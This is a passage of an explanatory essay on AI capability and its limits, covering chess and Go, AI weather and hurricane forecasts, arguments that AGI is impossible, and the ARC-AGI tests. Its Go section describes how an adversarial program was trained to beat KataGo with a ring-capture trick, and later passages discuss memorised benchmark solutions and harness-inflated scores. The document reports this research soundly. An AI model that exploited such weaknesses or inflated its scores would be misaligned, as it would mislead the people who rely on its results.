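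Chess programs show signs of approaching this ceiling. Doubling an engine's thinking time against a copy of itself can add 100 rating points or more at very fast speeds, but only a few tens at slower ones. Engine championships now start games from deliberately unbalanced openings, because most games from the normal starting position would be draws. Nobody can measure the remaining distance exactly, because chess has far too many possible positions for a computer to solve the game by checking them all. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, gives the number as 10⁴⁷.

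In Go, which has almost no draws, handicaps are another way to measure the gap between humans and machines. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a leading Go program that also learned by self-play. Shin began each game with two extra stones on the board, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) calls a handicap necessary. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the extra stones were worth a lead of about 18 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning. Shin still lost the first game, then won the next two. Professionals had previously done badly against KataGo with the same handicap.

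Shin had five hours per game and KataGo only 20 seconds per move, so the program was not at full strength. Even so, the match suggests that a lead of 18 points, on a board with 361 intersections, is roughly what the best human needs to play evenly against a program that people have almost no chance of beating on equal terms. Making modestly better moves can be enough to win nearly every game.

### How a weak strategy beats a superhuman program

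KataGo had a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls sharply only one move before the capture. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

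The adversary otherwise plays Go terribly and loses to amateurs. But people can learn its trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat any opponent.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games, which stopped the original adversary. But after further training, an adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation of the trick. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, but a new variation beat the final defender 90% of the time. Finally, they replaced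 KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness, but an adversary still won 78% of games.

Defending against any one known attack took little compute, and the defences made new attacks harder to find. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with far more such training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical. As of mid-2024, though, no defence had held up against a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only equally strong opponents may never explore positions those opponents would avoid.

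No single rating can represent these results, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. KataGo is superhuman in its average play against ordinary opponents, but it also makes losing blunders that a human beginner could learn to avoid.

ASI requires more than strong average performance. It would have to outperform a whole research field, and a much smaller team found a way to beat KataGo. The team used computing power that would not have been available to the experts in Genewein and colleagues' comparison, who are limited to 2010 technology. However, carrying out the method takes only a board and stones. How much such a weakness matters depends on the task. It could be disastrous in computer security, where attackers search for mistakes, but less serious in a science such as weather forecasting, where there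 is no opponent.

### The limit on weather forecasts

A conventional forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The measurements have errors and gaps, and the errors grow. In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. If the starting error is one-eighth of the size that would make a forecast useless, it reaches that size after three doublings, or 15 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to this work.

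If the doubling time were constant, forecasts would have no fixed limit, since every halving of the starting error would add another five days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real situation is worse, because errors on small scales, such as the position of a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in a large weather system and then spread to larger scales. Better measurements leave only the smaller, faster-growing errors, so each improvement adds less time than the last. If, for illustration, one halving added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, even nearly perfect measurements would add less than ten days in total, and this limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

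Later estimates of the limit are somewhat higher. One study found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Experiments with detailed models gave about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. The limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasts of averages, such as whether a winter will be mild, can reach further ahead because they also draw on slowly changing influences like ocean temperatures.

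Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They took 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, and adjusted the starting conditions until each forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts with longer adjustments, some skill lasted to 33 days, but the forecasts met the usual threshold for usefulness for only 27.5 days.

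This shows that GraphCast can produce accurate forecasts a month ahead from the right starting conditions, but finding those conditions required knowing how the weather turned out. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, the error fell by at most 21%.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models generally lack the butterfly effect, meaning that tiny errors grow far too slowly in them. This is another reason to doubt that GraphCast reveals the true limit of the atmosphere's predictability. The paper attributes the slow error growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A model can learn the average influence of thunderclouds on larger weather systems without representing a single thundercloud,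 so it avoids the errors they would introduce.

The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. The version that moves forward one hour at a time has more realistic error growth but makes useful forecasts only two days ahead. A model can therefore make excellent forecasts and still be a poor guide to how far ahead weather can be predicted.

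Hassanzadeh and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with claimed limits. An earlier estimate held that forecasting purely from past weather would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but current AI models need only about 40 years. The estimate applied only to a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today, while neural networks learn patterns that apply across many days and places. The two-week limit is different because it comes from the growth of errors in the atmosphere, which a better learning method cannot change. The exact length of that limit remains uncertain.

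### AI hurricane forecasts

Forecasters have not reached that limit, and recent progress on hurricanes shows how much forecasts could still improve. Large air currents steer a hurricane, while small-scale processes near its centre determine its strength, so forecasters used to rely on separate models to predict path and strength. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a single model that predicts both. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the previous rate of progress, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

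The model has also done well on storms that nobody had yet seen. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September it had predicted storm tracks in 2026 better than every other public model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models had first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's had indicated the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

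The National Hurricane Center is a harder test for AI than a chess champion, because its official forecasts come from an organised group of experts who can consult many models and have used DeepMind's since 2025. DeepMind's narrow AI system predicted storm tracks better on its own than these experts did with its help.

### Feedback and limits

In games and weather forecasting, machines passed people where feedback was plentiful and easy to get. A Go program can score its own games using the rules, so it can learn from millions of them. A weather model's predictions can be checked against decades of records, and soon afterward against new weather. Mathematics has a similar advantage when a computer can check a proof. But a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it may be unclear why. Results from Go are therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI could surpass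 people at running companies.

Room for improvement also runs out for different reasons in chess and weather forecasting. In chess, a perfect player cannot do better than draw against another perfect player. Even a perfect reasoner would have to forecast the weather from imperfect measurements. An ASI could design better instruments and decide where to place them, and it might help people build houses that survive storms. But if the current estimates are roughly right, it still could not predict a particular storm two months ahead.

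## A claimed proof that learning from data cannot produce human-level AI

The programs that surpassed people at Go and weather forecasting did so by learning, and the current approach to AGI relies on learning too. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that learning from human data cannot produce human-level AI in any realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist, but they argue that nobody could find it by learning from examples of human behaviour.

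### Dr Ingenia's problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of what people do. Each record pairs a situation with a person's behaviour in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves as people might in new situations. The conditions are generous:

- The records contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can sample them at will.
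- Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program definitely exists.
- The method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.
- The program only has to match human behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and people might choose any of ten in a given situation. A random choice is human-like 1% of the time. The program must beat chance by at least 1/n^d, where *n* is the length of the situation's description in bits and *d* is a fixed number. If *n* is 100 and *d* is 2, a program that chooses a human-like behaviour 1.01% of the time meets the requirement. According to the theorem, no method can efficiently achieve even this.

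### What makes a problem hard

A method is efficient, in the technical sense, if the number of steps it needs grows like *n*² or *n*³ rather than like 2^*n*. When *n* is 300, *n*³ is 27 million, but 2^*n* is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A host might choose party guests under conditions such as "invite Ann, Bob or Carla" and "invite Dan, or leave out Ann, or leave out Eve". Anyone can quickly check whether a guest list meets every condition. Finding such a list is much harder, because 300 possible guests allow 2³⁰⁰ lists, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every puzzle of this kind.

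NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give us an efficient method for solving every problem in NP. The guest-list puzzle is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and particular cases can be easy. If every condition mentions only two guests, the host can solve the puzzle quickly. If the condition is "invite Ann or Bob", leaving out Ann forces the host to invite Bob, which may force out Carla, and so on down a single chain. When a condition mentions three guests, the host who leaves one out still has to choose between the other two, and these choices multiply.

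### How the proof works

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string with a label of 0 or 1. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does: either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. This is difficult because labels that follow a program perfectly can look random to anyone who doesn't know the program.

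The argument of van Rooij and colleagues is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give its examples to the method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, even the best one will fail the test. The result therefore reveals which case is true.
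5. Ingenia's method would then solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. If that is impossible, the method cannot exist.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only appears human-like. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and combine the pieces would solve the whole problem.

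### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in step 2, which applies Ingenia's method to data that have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour could fail on these data without contradiction. The proof works only if the method can learn from every source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. That is a much stronger requirement, and computer scientists already knew that some efficient programs are too hard to learn from examples.

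The proof would also show that computers cannot learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, although a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would even show that a computer cannot learn to separate dark images from bright ones, which only requires measuring their average brightness. The mathematics would stay the same, because the only fact about human behaviour the proof uses is that a computer could efficiently generate samples of it.

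According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this one restriction on the data as significant. But it excludes very little, since data scrambled by a cryptographic function satisfy it too. Human behaviour has far more structure than that. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people rarely produce random strings of letters. Such structure might make human behaviour an easy case of a hard problem, like the party conditions that mention only two guests, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it does.

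Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's generous conditions are a reason to trust the result, because real engineers have worse data and a harder task. Guerzhoy answers that requiring the method to handle arbitrary data may make Ingenia's problem harder than the real one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for building human-like AI.

One possible repair to the proof relies on the fact that people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message, whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and the learning problem may become easier if the data include their working. If the data leave out a secret key, neither an AI nor another person can predict the encrypted message. A successful repair would also need a precise mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

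Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2026, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale.

### Children, evolution and approximation

The existence of human minds does not directly contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about how hard it is to find a human-like program. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that such a program may run efficiently once found. But children learn to behave like the people around them, partly from examples, and the theorem covers every learning method, including whatever a child's brain does. If it applied to human behaviour, children could not learn that behaviour efficiently either.

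Children inherit much of what they need for learning, but evolution had to find it first. Four billion years of evolution is only about 10¹⁷ seconds, far too short for a search that grows exponentially. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if no efficient physical process can produce human-level language, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds it easier to believe that P equals NP, though that view is unpopular.

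A defender of the theorem could answer that evolution never had to match a target, because "human behaviour" simply meant whatever the people it produced did. This is a good defence, but it limits what the theorem implies about AGI. AGI and ASI are defined by performance, so engineers don't have to match human behaviour either. In Ingenia's problem, a brilliant Go move that no person would play counts as a mistake. AlphaZero learned to play without any human games, so its training was not an attempt to solve Ingenia's problem.

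Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the theorem already allows for very poor approximations, since the program only has to do slightly better than chance. They infer that existing AI systems fail even this standard and seem human-like only in undemanding tests. That is hard to accept, because language models predict human text far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues do accept that AI can succeed in very simple situations, and expect errors to become overwhelming as complexity grows. However, the theorem only describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. It doesn't specify the size at which failure should begin, so it cannot show that an ordinary conversation is already too complex.

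### The hardness assumption in 2026

The theorem depends on the assumption that no efficient method can solve NP-hard problems, even by using random choices. This is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy describes both assumptions as widely believed but unproven.

Refuting the exponential time hypothesis, which AI-produced candidate refutations have put in doubt, would not be enough to overturn the theorem, because the theorem rests on a different assumption. If solving the guest-list puzzle took 2^√*n* steps instead of 2^*n*, the hypothesis would be false, but a puzzle with a million guests would still take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. P versus NP remains open, and the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* argues that there is no viable approach to settling it. The theorem would fail if P equalled NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would still not establish its conclusion about AGI, because the gap between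 arbitrary data and human behaviour would remain.

### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose's argument that the mind is not a computer would rule out human-level AI on any ordinary computer, however engineers designed it. Lucas's version, from 1961, runs as follows:

1. A computer follows fixed rules, so the mathematical statements it can prove are those of some formal system, F. Lucas described a machine as "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", in a passage quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025).
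2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove G. So G is true.
4. A mathematician can see that G is true, and can therefore do something the computer cannot.

The best-known reply, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, concerns the last step. The mathematician has only shown that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could simply see this about a system as complicated as a human mind. Experts have wrongly believed much simpler systems to be consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that it led to a contradiction.

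Penrose tried to avoid this difficulty by imagining a mathematician who learns that F contains every method of proof available to people. A mathematician who trusts those methods would conclude that F is consistent and that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so F does not contain every human method. Hutter's objection that minds are fallible applies here too. A person could also be a machine that cannot work out its own rules.

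The argument also has little bearing on what AI can achieve in practice. Nearly all published mathematics can be derived from standard axioms, which a computer can use too.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that produce intelligence. They first made the case in a 2022 book and defend it against more recent objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models. People and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing and whose parts depend on one another and on context. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

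The technical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters as an example of a non-ergodic process. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all possible outcomes grows by 5% per round. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, a typical player who started with $100 has 52 cents, but a few extremely lucky players raise the average to about $13,150.

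The usual statistical guarantees for machine learning assume that a model will face the same kind of data in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because new situations keep arising that past data don't represent. If they are right, excellent results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

That is a real difficulty, but a system can work well without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex, including the atmosphere, yet AI weather forecasts are useful more than a week ahead. General intelligence might also need only partial models, and Landgrebe and Smith do not establish how good those models would have to be. *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence* (2024), a response to their book, proposes hybrid systems that evolve, which would at least avoid relying on a model that never changes.

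People live in the same changing world as machines. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation and that the mind is entirely physical. A physical system can therefore respond this way without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, and they give no convincing reason why a machine would need one.

David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture and that nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. Those are good reasons to doubt that anyone will build an exact simulation. They also argue that even an exact simulation could not forecast an open environment, but a living brain can't either, and it is still intelligent.

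Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail on sequences absent from their training material, and they distrust benchmark scores that suggest otherwise. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws, and several companies' models could reproduce some official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

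AI proofs of previously open mathematical statements are better evidence against the prediction, because nobody had written those proofs before. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has explicit rules, unlike a negotiation or a friendship. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about how well AI will handle social life.

### Possibility is also unproven

Because these arguments fail, there is no proof that AGI is impossible, but their failure doesn't prove that it is possible. The universal approximation theorem doesn't prove it either. The theorem states that a large enough neural network can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, this doesn't show that training on a finite amount of data will ever find the right network. The human brain shows that matter can be intelligent, but not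 that the current approach will produce AGI. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

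## The ARC puzzles: a test built to show what AI lacks

Even if no proof can settle what AI can learn, tests can show what it has not learned yet. François Chollet, whose 2017 essay had dismissed the idea of general intelligence, designed the best-known test of this kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill rather than intelligence. Developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by playing far more games than a person could in a lifetime.

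Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for the range of tasks the system can learn, how much they differ from anything it has met before, what knowledge it started with and how much experience it needed. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they now play equally well. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

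The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That is a stricter standard than matching a typical person at most tasks, because a system might do that only after far more training than a person needs.

### An example puzzle

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzle below is invented and easier than most. G, R, B and Y stand for grey, red, blue and yellow, and dots are empty cells.

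```
Example 1               Example 2               Test

G G . .      R R . .    B . . .      . . . .    . G . Y      ? ? ? ?
G . . .  ->  R . . .    . . G .  ->  . . B .    . G . .  ->  ? ? ? ?
. . . .      . . . .    . G G G      . B B B    . G G .      ? ? ? ?
. . . R      . . . .    . . . .      . . . .    . . . .      ? ? ? ?
```

In both examples, the grey shape takes on the colour of the single coloured cell, which then disappears. The answer is a yellow L where the grey one was, with the top-right corner empty.

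Real grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas, such as the idea that neighbouring cells can form an object. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical training. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1.

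### From GPT-3 to o3

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried vast numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 5% in 2024. Later in 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters for each puzzle before it answers.

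In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. If the cost rose in proportion to computing power, each puzzle cost more than $3,000, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. On average, each doubling of computing power added less than two percentage points.

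The cost soon fell. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88% for 67 cents per puzzle at its lowest reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Reasoning models: an extension and perhaps a breakthrough

GPT-4o normally answered immediately. OpenAI trained o3 to reason in writing before answering, using reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning that led to correct answers. This works best on problems whose answers a computer can check. By training on many such problems, the model gets better at trying an idea, checking it and starting again if it fails.

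A model trained this way can use more computation on a harder problem by reasoning for longer or by making many separate attempts. If 30% of the attempts at an ARC puzzle produce the correct grid and the rest produce many different wrong ones, the most common answer is very likely to be right. OpenAI did not publish how o3 chose among its attempts. Chollet guessed that a second model guided a search through possible lines of reasoning, somewhat as AlphaZero's network guides its search through chess moves.

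Reasoning extends the current approach, but there is also a good case for calling it a breakthrough. Before o3, four years of larger models and more data had added only five points to the ARC score. Chollet had said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's focus on language models. When o3 appeared, Chollet called its result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in a statement that the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced.

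Chollet thinks reasoning lets a model adapt to a task it has never seen, and that without it a model can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. The *ARC-AGI-3* report adds that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason before answering.

There are reasons to be less impressed. Step-by-step reasoning dates from 2022 and reinforcement learning is much older, so o3 combined known ideas. OpenAI had also trained it on ARC's public practice puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a correct grid shows that a model has learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related puzzles.

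The foundation argues that reasoning models work well only where they have plenty of background knowledge and where a computer can check the answers during training. Human reasoning, by contrast, is described as not bound by knowledge of a field. This overstates the difference, since a doctor reasons better about symptoms than about contract law, but people do seem to need far less specialised practice than the models do.

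### ARC-AGI-2 and the effect of practice

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids but made the rules harder, for instance by requiring several steps or using shapes as symbols. More than 400 people tried the puzzles, which took about five minutes each on average. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

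By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Smaller systems also caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the competition's 85% target with systems that run without an internet connection, and that the winner scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model and four modest graphics chips.

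Practice probably explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most puzzles in the hidden test will resemble at least one practice puzzle. The *ARC-AGI-3* report notes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the code used in ARC's files, although the instructions did not give the code or mention ARC. Its training must therefore have included plenty of ARC material, but this doesn't show how much the practice raised its score.

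Systems other than language models can also solve some of these puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. That score is low, but by Chollet's definition, cost and training also matter.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

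ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but receives no instructions or goal and must work out what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones so that practicing on the public games helps less.

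The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. The scoring caps the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An AI that completes only the first three levels, each in the baseline number of actions, gets 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it gets 10%.

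The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if just two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so a typical person would probably not score 100%. The baseline for each level also comes only from the people who completed it.

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

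This connecting software is called a harness. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large gain for two months.

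The adapter result also deserves some weight, because human players keep their memories between moves and the adapter's features are not specific to these games. Harnesses built for the games are less informative. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a harness that reached 99% on the public games without changing the models. The foundation leaves public games out of its official scores because designers can study them in advance.

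| Version | Released | Average human time | Early AI score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes per puzzle | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | About 10 minutes per game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% with adapter, 70.3% without |

Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%. Using AI to play the games is still expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

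But Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

This doesn't quite make Astra as intelligent as a person by Chollet's 2019 definition. The score counts only actions within a game, while the definition also counts earlier experience, and Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The score does show that a pretrained model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from very little experience of it. Far smaller systems can do this to a lesser extent. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card. It tested guesses about the rules in short bursts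 of actions and recorded the results in files.

### Does each new version move the target?

A user in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that models would score highly on ARC-AGI-3, enthusiasts would announce that AGI was near, Chollet would answer that companies had gamed the test, and ARC-AGI-4 would follow. Models have since scored highly, and a fourth version is on the way. But the foundation responded more generously than the user expected. It called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, while declining to call the model AGI.

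The foundation accepts that its tests must change as AI improves. It aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so a test has served its purpose once the gap it measured has closed. On this view, a test only has to consist of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. When o3's results came out, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise such a test any more.

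That is a reasonable way to look for missing abilities, but it makes the series one-sided, because a low score counts against AGI while a high score only leads to the next test. The method also depends on which puzzles the designers think of. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A low score could therefore reflect a narrow weakness, just as a person who is bad at crosswords may be good at most other things.

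Designers can still find gaps in what AI can do, but developers are closing them faster. The time each version of the test lasted shows this better than any single score. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. A model had reached 89% on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months of the test's release, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months.

The next version may not fit the series' principle that tasks should be easy for humans. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and that its tasks will require new ideas. If these are small inventions like those people make every day, the tasks could still be easy for humans. If they are ideas that few people ever have, an AI's failure would not show that it falls short of AGI, which only has to match a typical person.

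### Humanity's First Exam

A different test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), checks for gaps in everyday tasks with 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The models had to answer without tools.

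The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five average 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest at 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 73.7%.

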